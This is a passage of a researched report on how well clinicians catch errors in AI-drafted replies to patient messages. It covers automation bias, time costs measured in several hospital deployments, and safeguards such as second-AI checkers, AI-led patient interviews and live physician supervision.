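Clinician review may leave many errors in place. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of clinicians working with language models. AI help improved documentation quality, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%.

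### Why errors get past reviewers

**Rare errors.** Suppose one draft in 200 leaves out something dangerous and a nurse reviews 40 drafts a day. She will see one such draft in an average five-day week, and the other 199 drafts will have no such omission. If she misses it, she may never find out. Skipping the check would save her time every day, and she would seldom see any sign that skipping it had done harm.

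The Romanian survey fits this explanation, since users who had caught an error reported checking more. The lung trial fits it less well, because pathologists seldom adopted the AI's errors even though it was wrong in only 2.3% of assisted readings. However, they knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them alert.

Language models write confidently whether or not they are right, so their errors lack the hesitant or clumsy wording that might make a reviewer suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that this makes automation bias worse, but notes that the studies it found hadn't tested the idea directly. In related evidence from CORA, physicians gave up right answers much more often when a wrong one seemed to have a source behind it. Correct details from the chart might have a similar effect in a reply to a patient.

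**Omissions.** Ellen's draft doesn't ask about breathlessness, and a nurse will notice this only if she suspects a clot and thinks of the question herself. Even a clinician who checks every line of every draft could miss most omissions, because the text doesn't show what was left out.

A general impression of quality doesn't help reviewers much in catching errors. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which reviewers rated AI-written and physician-written summaries as equally good overall, even though the AI-written ones contained more errors, mainly omissions. *First, do NOHARM* argues that in medical advice, too, an incomplete answer looks the same as a complete one to clinicians who trust the system.

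Reviewers can do well when they already know what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor checking a note about a visit can compare it with their memory of the conversation, but a nurse answering a message from the shared inbox may never have met the patient.

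**Time pressure.** People are more likely to defer to an answer when it is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Correcting a wrong name takes seconds, but the nurse has to phone Ellen to find out whether she might have a clot. With forty messages waiting, the nurse is likely to do the quick checks first, which mostly catch the least important errors.

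These causes reinforce each other. A dangerous omission in a well-written draft is rare, gives no visible sign and takes the most time to find. Better models could make these omissions harder to catch, because they make fewer of the crude mistakes that might remind reviewers to be careful. They could still make patients safer overall if dangerous errors became rare enough.

### When reviewers reject good advice

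Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. In an August 2026 essay in JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct it is likely to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence, which includes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The meta-analysis found that people working with AI did worse than AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than the people. The review found that physician-AI teams did not outperform either AI alone or the best clinicians.

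One explanation is that people distrust advice from software even when they know it is more accurate. The essay reports that this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts. It also argues that physicians may lose skills they no longer practise, which would make them worse reviewers over time.

In the CORA study, the same physicians made both kinds of mistake. The table shows how each decision ended, calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.

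| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians were right in 70.8% of decisions alone and 82.6% with CORA's help, while CORA's own answers were right in 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 decisions where CORA had been right. In 61 of those 67, they had started with a wrong answer and did not accept CORA's correction. In the other six, they changed a right answer to a wrong one.

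*First, do NOHARM* found similar results in a test closer to everyday practice. It asked 101 American generalist physicians to write management plans for cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. Every physician worked on some cases without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked. Plans were better with AI, but still scored below those that leading models wrote alone. Physicians often left out appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4. Those using it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case.

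The same trial supports keeping the physicians. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's answers, because each included things the other had missed. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a related finding from written cases, where groups of several people and several AIs were the most accurate because the people and the AIs made different errors.

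Not everyone accepts the pessimistic average. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from a meta-analysis that reached a similar conclusion and argues that their designs did not adequately account for how people learn to work with an AI. If so, practice might improve the results, but only if reviewers find out when they were wrong, which often doesn't happen in a message queue.

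Most of the evidence in the JAMA essay comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. Two of them also have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The essay's argument is strongest for tasks with a clear right answer and an AI that has all the relevant facts. It is weaker for portal drafts, because the AI may not have the full chart and the clinician may know things it doesn't, such as how the clinic books blood tests or that a patient plays down symptoms.

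The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm, which the counts of right and wrong answers in the table don't reflect. The physicians fixed 31 errors and spoiled 67 good answers, so review would still be worthwhile if fixing an error prevented, on average, more than about 2.2 times the harm caused by spoiling a good answer. In an inbox that ratio could easily be higher, because a nurse who accepts a bad draft may leave a clot untreated, while one who rejects a good draft will usually lose only a few minutes writing an adequate reply herself.

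Rejecting a draft can also do harm. In the Boston simulation, GPT-4's drafts were more likely than the oncologists' own replies to include safety-net advice, meaning a plan for what to do if things changed. A doctor who replaces a long draft with two lines may correct an error about urgency but also remove that advice.

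## How much time review takes

Hospitals adopted AI drafting mainly to save clinicians' time, but a reviewer has to read the draft as well as the patient's message. The live trials that timed this work ran in 2023 and 2024, mostly with GPT-4. They are too old to show how good drafts are now, but they still show how reviewers spend their time.

### Four deployments

Garcia and colleagues at Stanford compared a 35-day trial with the 35 days before it. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) at UC San Diego used a stronger design in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. They randomly assigned primary care physicians to get drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 colleagues who got none.

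In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied a Dutch-speaking hospital in Groningen. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) uses logs from NYU Langone Health. Both compare replies that began from a draft with replies written without one.

| Site | Dates | Clinicians | Messages | Drafts used | Reading and writing time |
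|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July–August 2023 | 162 | 12,844 replies | 20% | No significant change in either |
| UC San Diego | Summer 2023 | 52, plus 70 without drafts | 10,679 replies | Not reported | Reading 22% longer; writing not significantly changed |
| NYU Langone Health | October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | Over 55,000 received | 19% | Total 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Groningen | March–June 2024 | 100 | 919 replies | 58% | Reading 53 seconds with a draft, 34 without; writing 74 against 88; total 153 against 157 |

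In the Groningen data, the times for replies written with a draft include only replies that kept a fair amount of the draft's text. The reading and writing times don't add up to the totals because they are all medians.

Stanford's result does not establish that drafts left reply time unchanged. Replies took 12 seconds longer on average during the trial, but the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 6 seconds to an increase of about 29. Clinicians also started from a draft in only about 11% of their replies. Even if each of those drafts had saved a full minute, the average would have fallen by less than 7 seconds, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

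At UC San Diego, reading time rose by 22%, or about 6 seconds on a typical message. Writing time fell by 6%, or about 4 seconds, which could be due to chance. The physicians' replies also became 18% longer.

The NYU and Groningen comparisons are harder to interpret because clinicians chose when to use a draft. They may have used drafts for easier messages, which would have taken less time anyway. Clinicians who started a blank reply may also have read the draft first, so NYU's 355 seconds could include time spent reading drafts they rejected.

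Clinicians at NYU used about a fifth of the drafts, so a saving of 24 seconds on each averages out to roughly 5 seconds across all replies. Looking at rejected drafts would cancel that saving if it added 6 seconds to each of the other replies, which is about the extra reading time at UC San Diego. NYU Tandon also reports that the time clinicians spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the saving.

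NYU's software also wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If the 19% is a share of replies, as seems likely, only about one draft in 25 was used in a reply.

*An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports a somewhat better result. In a pilot with 323 staff in 13 specialties, users saved an average of 13 seconds a message when they used a draft. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3, although clinicians used drafts more often than scheduling staff did. A clinic that wanted to save time might give drafts to support staff first, but support staff are less likely than clinicians to recognise that a sore calf could be a clot.

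### What counts as using a draft

Part of the gap between Stanford's 20% and Groningen's 58% comes from how the researchers counted. Stanford's figure averages each clinician's own rate, so a pharmacist who answered 17 messages counts as much as a nurse who answered 190. Pooling all the replies that had a draft available gives about 14%.

The 58% figure from Groningen is the share of replies in which the clinician clicked to start from the draft. To exclude accidental clicks, the researchers counted a draft as used only if at least 10% of its wording matched the message sent. More than half of the clicked drafts fell below that threshold, leaving 227 of the 919 replies, or about a quarter. A second measure of overlap suggests the threshold may be too strict, because a typical reply that fell below it still shared 58% of its words with the draft, compared with 16% for a reply begun from a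 blank page.

Clinicians may also click the button for starting with a draft for reasons that have little to do with the draft's content. At UC San Diego, that button also added the physician's sign-off to the message.

The staff and their messages also differed. Groningen's neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and its oncologists in 21%, though the AI had the same instructions for all specialties. At Stanford, primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts and primary care nurses used 11%. Groningen gave access only to clinicians who had completed an online course, who may have been keener than their colleagues. Groningen's clinicians sent about nine replies each in 16 weeks, whereas Stanford's averaged 79 in five weeks, so the Groningen figures come from people with little practice using the tool.

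Better instructions to the model sometimes increase clinicians' use of its drafts. Use at NYU rose from 12% to 20% as the team refined them. But Hu and colleagues describe a pilot by Afshar and colleagues in which new instructions reduced complaints about the drafts without increasing their use. Use in that pilot later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, after 17 nurses had joined the physicians. Clinicians there sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing, so even a high rate of use can involve a lot of rewriting.

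### When a draft saves time

Suppose that reading a draft takes 20 seconds and that a usable draft saves 60 seconds of writing. These figures are invented. The reviewer spends the 20 seconds on every draft but gains the 60 only when the draft is usable. If u is the share of usable drafts, the average saving per message is:

60u − 20 seconds

This is positive only when u is greater than 20/60, so drafting saves time only if more than one draft in three is usable. The table applies the same invented figures to 100 messages.

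| Usable drafts | Minutes spent reading drafts | Minutes of writing saved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 20 | 13 minutes lost |
| 50 | 33 | 50 | 17 minutes saved |
| 70 | 33 | 70 | 37 minutes saved |

Longer drafts take more time to read, so a larger share of them must be usable for clinicians to break even. If each draft takes 40 seconds to read and a usable one still saves 60 seconds before subtracting reading time, two in three must be usable.

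The Groningen medians give a less favourable ratio than the invented figures. Clinicians who kept much of a draft spent 19 seconds longer before starting their reply and 14 seconds less writing it. On those numbers, drafting would lose time even if every draft were usable. However, these clinicians wrote a median of 54 words in about the same total time as clinicians who started from a blank page, whose median was 34.

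Short drafts look more promising. When Groningen's clinicians kept much of a short draft, the reply they sent had a median of 35 words and took 117 seconds in total. Replies written without a draft were almost the same length and took 157 seconds. The 40-second difference comes from only 53 replies, and the patients' messages may have been easier to answer, but it suggests that some of the time drafts could save is spent on longer replies.

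A clinic can also improve the result by drafting replies to fewer messages, which NYU Tandon mentions as a possible improvement. In the first row of the table, 20 of the 100 drafts are usable. If the software drafted replies to only 40 of the messages, and those drafts included 16 of the 20 usable ones, staff would spend 13 minutes reading and save 16 minutes of writing. They would save about 3 minutes overall instead of losing 13.

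Newer systems may save clinicians more time than they take. In the Mayo Clinic comparison, clinicians judged that 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, against about 70% from the hospital's own systems. If we use the invented times and count only those drafts as usable, Epic's drafts would lose about 5 minutes per 100 messages and the hospital's would save 37. But the clinicians rated the drafts for a study, and nobody timed them answering patients.

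### Estimating edits without a clock

In 2026, Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. They paid clinicians to write good replies to 300 real portal messages and 100 partly synthetic ones, then compared those replies with AI drafts.

The software splits the clinician's reply into sentences and looks for matching content in the draft. It counts unmatched sentences in the reply as expected additions, because the clinician would have to write them, and unmatched content in the draft as expected deletions. The language model that does the matching agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

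For example, a clinician might write four sentences in answer to Ellen, the woman with the sore calf, while the AI drafts eight, two of which match. The clinician would have to add two sentences and delete six. The draft's precision, the share of it that can stay, is 2/8, or 25%. Its recall, the share of the clinician's reply that it already covers, is 2/4, or 50%. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

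2 × 0.25 × 0.50 ÷ (0.25 + 0.50) = 0.33

Three small open models averaged 0.10 on the real messages and 0.16 on the partly synthetic ones. Training them on pairs of better and worse replies, built around themes such as empathy and asking about symptoms, raised the averages to 0.14 and 0.20. The best trained model reached 0.25 on the partly synthetic messages, close to the 0.26 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored when its instructions explained the themes.

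Seegmiller and colleagues interpret a score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing, compared with deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. In Ellen's example, deleting and rewriting would take 12 changes (eight deletions and four additions). Editing the draft takes eight, which is a third fewer and matches the score of 0.33. But a clinician who clicks the button for a blank reply has only four sentences to write. Editing means deleting six sentences and writing two, so it is quicker only if the six deletions take less time than writing two more sentences.

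A low score also doesn't have to mean a bad draft. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best models. Clinicians at work may edit less than the score predicts because they accept wording they wouldn't have chosen, as the oncologists in the Boston simulation did.

The drafts' clearest weakness was that they rarely asked patients questions. Clinicians asked about medication in 30% of their replies, while the untrained small models did so in 5% of drafts. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether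 she could be pregnant.

Two scores measure whether a draft asks about symptoms or medications when the clinician did. On the partly synthetic messages, training raised the symptom score from 0.17 to 0.79 and the medication score from 0.08 to 0.49. The scores don't measure which symptoms or medications the draft asks about, so a draft could still ask Ellen about her dizziness but not her calf.

The researchers compared texts and never used the drafts on live messages or timed a clinician editing one. Some reports of the study went further than this evidence. Dartmouth's press release suggested that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves, and the urgent-care journal JUCM repeated this. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, wrote that drafts often create more editing work than they save. Patient Care Online (2026)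 was more careful and noted that the team has yet to measure editing time.

The optimistic claims also don't come from timing people at work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said in the press release that better-matched drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. He also guessed that the benefit would become substantial only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of a draft's content.

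### Why clinicians can feel less burdened

At Stanford, 73 clinicians answered surveys before and after the trial. Their average score for the mental load of inbox work fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Of 13 written comments about time, 12 were positive, even though the logged time did not fall.

Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long. One participant said the drafts helped with "translation", or turning medical understanding into language for patients. Hu and colleagues report that in another pilot, by Yan and colleagues, 72% of the clinicians surveyed believed the tool could reduce mental load, while 41% believed it could reduce time in the inbox.

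Clinicians may also feel better about what they send. One physician at UC San Diego said the drafts' empathic tone made it feel better to send the message. Clinicians in Groningen and San Diego also wrote longer replies without spending significantly more time on them. These could be benefits that time measurements don't capture, although patients don't necessarily want longer replies.

However, the Stanford surveys are weak evidence that the drafts caused the relief. Fewer than half of the participants answered both, and there was no comparison group. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have helped and that people may respond differently when they know researchers are studying them. The average clinician in the trial also started a reply from a draft only about nine times in five weeks. Survey respondents may have used more drafts, but nine seem too few to reduce anyone's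 exhaustion much.

A minority of users may get most of the benefit. Stanford's pharmacists were mostly willing to recommend the tool and its primary care nurses mostly weren't, though only seven pharmacists and five of these nurses answered. In a much larger study, AI scribes, which write visit notes from conversations, also helped some users more than others. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compares more than 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians. The 32% of users who used a scribe in over half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, but they may use it that often because it suits their work.

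### Whether pressure to save time weakens checking

Reviewers can save time by checking less, so faster review may be less safe. One physician at UC San Diego worried that a busy workload might lead to missed inaccuracies. The study there measured reading time, writing time, reply length and willingness to recommend the tool, and the Groningen study measured use, editing and time. Neither measured how many faulty drafts reviewers missed, so neither can show whether they missed more when hurried.

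Clinicians can use and edit a draft that contains a dangerous omission, so how often they used the drafts and how much they changed them doesn't show that use is safe. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues nevertheless take their results to imply safe use, noting that physicians reviewed every draft.

The timings give some indirect evidence of how closely physicians read the drafts. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the extra reading time at UC San Diego might reflect efforts to check for invented facts. But reading time rose by only about 6 seconds, and two drafts printed in the paper contain 103 and 160 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, the shorter one takes roughly 25 seconds. Physicians may therefore have skimmed many drafts before deciding whether to use them.

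They could still have read more closely while editing, and the printed examples show that some did. In one, the draft offered to prescribe the dose of a drug that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the pleasantries around the offer but replaced the offer itself with a concern about the dose's strength and side effects.

In Groningen, clinicians who kept much of the draft spent 53 seconds between last opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 54 seconds for those who discarded most of it. So clinicians who relied more on the drafts don't appear to have read them faster. But the log doesn't show whether they spent that time looking for a missing question or considering the tone.

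The logs may also miss some of the most careful checks. In all three studies that separated reading from writing, the reading clock started when the clinician last opened the message. If a nurse reads Ellen's message, looks up her medication list and then opens the message again, the time before that second opening may not count. The Groningen study also excluded replies with more than ten minutes of reading or six minutes of writing, because these probably reflected interruptions. This could also have excluded replies where the reviewer stopped to phone the patient.

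The risk depends partly on what a clinic does with the time it expects to save. In the invented example, a usable draft saves the reviewer 40 seconds. Opening the medication list and thinking about what the draft should have asked could easily take 45 seconds, though a nurse writing from scratch would also need to do some of this. If managers have already used the expected savings to give each reviewer more messages, a nurse who makes the full check falls behind. In a busy queue, even a small delay can add a lot to other patients' waiting times, which gives the nurse another reason to skip the check.

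## Changing the review step so that it catches more

A 20-hour course on AI didn't stop physicians in the Pakistani trial from following bad advice, so asking reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. Health systems can also change what the reviewer sees, when they see it, or what the AI does before the review. The table lists six such changes. None of the evidence for them comes from clinicians answering portal messages at work.

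| Change | Error it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI checks the draft | Errors of any kind in the draft | Test on stored messages; randomised trial of a similar warning on written diagnosis cases |
| The AI interviews the patient and a physician decides | Missing questions | Randomised trial with patient actors |
| A physician watches the AI's conversation live | Dangerous advice | Study of 100 patients at one clinic |
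| The AI drafts replies only to some messages | Anchoring on a poor draft | Proposal only |
| The reviewer works through a checklist | Omissions | Proposal only |
| The reviewer judges the message before seeing the draft | Anchoring on any draft | Randomised trial on written diagnosis cases |

### A second AI that checks the draft

Chen and colleagues at Stanford built software that checks a reply for the kinds of error in their catalogue before the reply reaches the patient. The software works in four steps.

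1. The software turns the patient's message into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It searches an archive of earlier exchanges for ones with the same physician, department and specialty. It then picks up to five in which the patient's message was most similar.
3. A language model reads the new message, the draft, details from the record and the past exchanges, including the clinicians' replies. It decides whether the draft contains an error and explains why.
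4. If it finds an error, the model receives the definitions of all 59 error codes. It chooses the ones that apply and gives a reason and a confidence score for each.

The past replies are there to show the model how this clinic usually handles such messages. A physician checked a sample of the retrieved exchanges and found about 86% of them helpful. To measure how much the past exchanges helped, Chen and colleagues also ran a version without them and compared both versions with a physician who had found 102 errors in 100 drafts.

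| | Without past exchanges | With past exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 30 of 102 | 59 of 102 |
| Sensitivity | 29.4% | 57.8% |
| Wrong flags | 102 | 75 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.7% | 44.0% |

Retrieval nearly doubled the number of errors found and reduced the number of false alarms. Still, 75 of the 134 flags were wrong. At the rate the checker flagged drafts in the larger set of 1,570, a nurse with 40 drafts a day would see about 26 warnings across eight drafts, about 15 of them wrong. She might start dismissing all the warnings after a few days.

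The 44% is a strict measure because a flag counted as right only if its code matched the physician's. When a flag only had to name the correct domain out of five, 59% were right. A wrong flag is also a minor burden if the nurse can dismiss it in seconds, and reading one or two wrong flags for each real error would be worthwhile if the real errors were missed clots. But many flags concern smaller matters. The checker's most common labels included ambiguous instructions, lack of empathy and messages that were too short. A clinic could show reviewers only the most serious codes, such as missed escalation, but it would first have to measure how accurate those flags are.

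An unflagged draft may still be unsafe. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts and the checker flagged 36, so at least 21 of the 64 unflagged drafts were faulty. The checker would probably catch a smaller share of faulty drafts in an ordinary inbox, because the test sample contained an unusually high share of flagged drafts. A rough correction for this puts its sensitivity nearer 40%.

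If a clinic's staff rarely gave safety-net advice in the past, a checker that retrieves their replies may accept drafts without it. The software also searches for matches to the whole message, so for Ellen it might find five exchanges about dizziness on lisinopril and none about a sore calf. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting messages by topic before searching.

They didn't show the flags to clinicians at work, so we can't tell from their test whether warnings change what reviewers do. A randomised trial of diagnosis gives some reason to think they do. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark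 and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three AI models and shown with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This is encouraging because flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points in the earlier Pakistani trial, which had a similar design. A single traffic light also takes less time to read than several error labels. But a nurse learns from it only that the draft is suspect, and she still has to work out what is wrong. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Deliberate errors may also be easier for other models to spot than omissions.

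Newer checkers also try to correct the text. *MedGuards* (2026) uses separate AI agents to detect an error, locate it and rewrite it, and did better than existing methods on four datasets in three languages. *CareGuardAI* (2026) scores a reply for clinical safety and for invented facts, then releases, rewrites or blocks it. In one example, a patient who was always thirsty suspected diabetes. The original reply said type 2 diabetes was most likely, and the corrected reply explained that thirst has several possible causes.

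In a test on 200 items, a version of CareGuardAI that checked only for clinical safety left 42% of replies with a high risk score for invented facts. When the system also checked for invented facts, the figure was 0.5%. However, the test measured success with the same scores the system used to decide when a reply was good enough, so the result was not an independent check. If a clinic used automatic correction, it would be sensible to show the reviewer what the software changed, because the changes could be a useful clue that the AI had misunderstood the patient.

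### Letting the AI ask the questions first

Even with a perfect checker, the nurse won't know whether Ellen's calf is swollen unless someone asks her. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system called g-AMIE that asks such questions before a physician gets involved.

g-AMIE interviews the patient by text. It asks about the main complaint and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it. A second AI agent checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or recommendation for that patient.

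The physician later opens a screen with the full transcript, a structured note and a draft message to the patient. The note includes the proposed diagnoses and plan. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

With this system, a physician would know whether Ellen was breathless before deciding what to tell her. But if she was breathless, she couldn't safely wait until the next morning for a physician's review, and g-AMIE's rules would prevent it from advising her in the meantime. A real service would need hard stops that alert a clinician during the interview. Physicians in the study also wanted more ways to escalate a case and contact the patient directly.

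Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Patient actors played each case once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both groups of clinicians followed g-AMIE's rules, so they took a history, gave no advice, and wrote a note and a draft message. More experienced physicians then reviewed everything without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

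| Measure | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed warning signs covered in the interview | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Top diagnosis correct, as judged by an AI | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after review rated good | 68% | 35% | 43% |

g-AMIE collected more information and its cases ended better, but the reviewers' own decisions were less impressive. The panel judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43% the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately, and in the other 7% there wasn't enough information to decide. So the reviewers approved nearly all of the messages, although other physicians thought many needed different edits.

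In half of g-AMIE's cases, the reviewers saw a clinically important reason to edit the plan. Across all groups, they often added tests or a higher level of care. They also removed invented details and shortened g-AMIE's long notes by deleting its explanations of the diagnosis. Yet their edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the other clinician group's.

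One explanation is that the clinicians' notes had more to fix. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that reviewers and panel members may have disagreed about what a note was for. For example, a reviewer might delete a possible diagnosis to shorten the note, and a panel member might count that as a loss. But the result doesn't support the idea that physician review reliably improves an AI's diagnosis.

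Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. This saving matters to a clinic that wants to replace consultations, but most portal messages don't get a consultation. For those messages, a transcript and a long note would probably take more time to review than a short draft. Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* by Stutz and Harris (2025), reports that reviewers found the work mentally demanding.

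The comparison also favoured the AI. None of the clinicians had trained in this workflow, and physicians aren't used to withholding advice while they take a history. The text format seems to have handicapped them too. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot of a newer AMIE in which physicians scored 57.5% for history-taking by text and 77.5% by audio. AMIE scored 78.3% in both, so its large lead in text almost disappeared in audio.

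In the same pilot, AMIE's score for observing and examining the patient rose from 43% by text to 70% with video and audio. For someone like Ellen, a camera might show a swollen leg. But both studies used actors working from prepared cases, who may describe symptoms much more clearly than a worried patient would.

### Watching the conversation live

AMIE has since talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who used it at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses and presented them as topics to discuss at the appointment.

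A physician watched each conversation from start to finish through a shared screen, with their own camera and microphone off. They had instructions to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- significant distress related to the AI;
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement;
- a request from the patient to stop.

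The physicians didn't stop any of the 100 conversations, but they spoke to three patients, either during the chat or at the end. In one case, the physician asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two interventions filled gaps in AMIE's questions or safety-net advice, the same kinds of omission that reviewers struggle to see in a draft.

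A run of 100 conversations without a stop makes a high rate of serious problems unlikely. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about 5%. But if 1% needed stopping, the chance would be more than a third, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be about 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a stop.

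Even these figures may be too reassuring. Brodeur and colleagues switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations, so they tested each model on only about 50 patients. They also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care, which removed many of those most likely to trigger a stop. The patients knew a physician was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

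The study also can't show how well live supervision works. Measuring that requires knowing how often supervisors step in when the AI says something dangerous, and the researchers recorded no such case. A supervisor who missed a dangerous omission would have reported no stops, as would one who watched a safe conversation.

Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe a looser arrangement for Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over. That probably lets one doctor follow several patients, but a patient could act on bad advice before the doctor reads it.

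Clinics can't rely on the later appointment to catch what a supervisor missed. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, providers at the Boston clinic said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient. Staff had to email the transcripts, so putting the summary in the patient's record could prevent some of these cases.

### Drafting only where a draft helps

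Some messages may be safer without a draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a study from NYU, suggests drafting replies only for messages likely to benefit, mainly to save reading time. This could also reduce anchoring, because a nurse would assess a symptom such as a sore calf without first reading the AI's interpretation. A clinic might keep drafts for bookings and refills but have clinicians write their own replies to any message that mentions a symptom.

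The Ohio State physicians' ratings partly support this idea. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* reports that 37% of drafts for general messages had a problem with gathering information, compared with 13% of drafts for clerical messages. But 53% of the clerical drafts had a problem with giving information, compared with 40% of the general ones. Clerical drafts therefore still need checking, though their mistakes are probably less dangerous.

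This selection depends on how well the software recognises symptoms. Ellen's message is mainly about her tablets, and software that labelled it as a medication question would still write a draft. A cautious rule would withhold the draft if any part of the message described a new symptom, even when the patient asked about something else.

Withholding drafts has a drawback too, because doctors who write without one may leave out safety-net advice, as the oncologists in the Boston simulation often did. A clinic could give doctors a short block of standard safety-net advice to adapt, containing no AI assessment of the patient.

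Health systems already use simple criteria to choose which messages get an AI draft, as Ochsner did when it limited drafting to routine questions. No study described here has compared selective drafting with drafting for every message and counted the errors that reached patients, so the safety benefit is plausible but unproven.

### A checklist for omissions

Chen and colleagues mention checklists as a way to catch omissions but didn't test one. For a message with a symptom, a checklist might have four questions:

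- Has the reply dealt with every symptom the patient mentions?
- What is the most serious plausible cause, and has anyone asked about its warning signs?
- Do the patient's medicines or past illnesses change the advice?
- Does the reply explain when to seek help, and how urgently?

Ellen's draft would pass the first question because it mentions her calf. The second should make the nurse think of a clot and notice that nobody has asked about swelling or breathlessness. To answer the third, the nurse would check the chart and find the diuretic and the earlier clot. The fourth would show her that the draft has no safety-net advice.

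The g-AMIE trial offers indirect support for a checklist. Examiners wrote ten warning-sign questions for each case, which the clinicians couldn't see, and the clinicians covered about half of them or fewer. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't need to ask all ten. Still, the result suggests that even clinicians concentrating on one patient leave out questions an examiner considers important.

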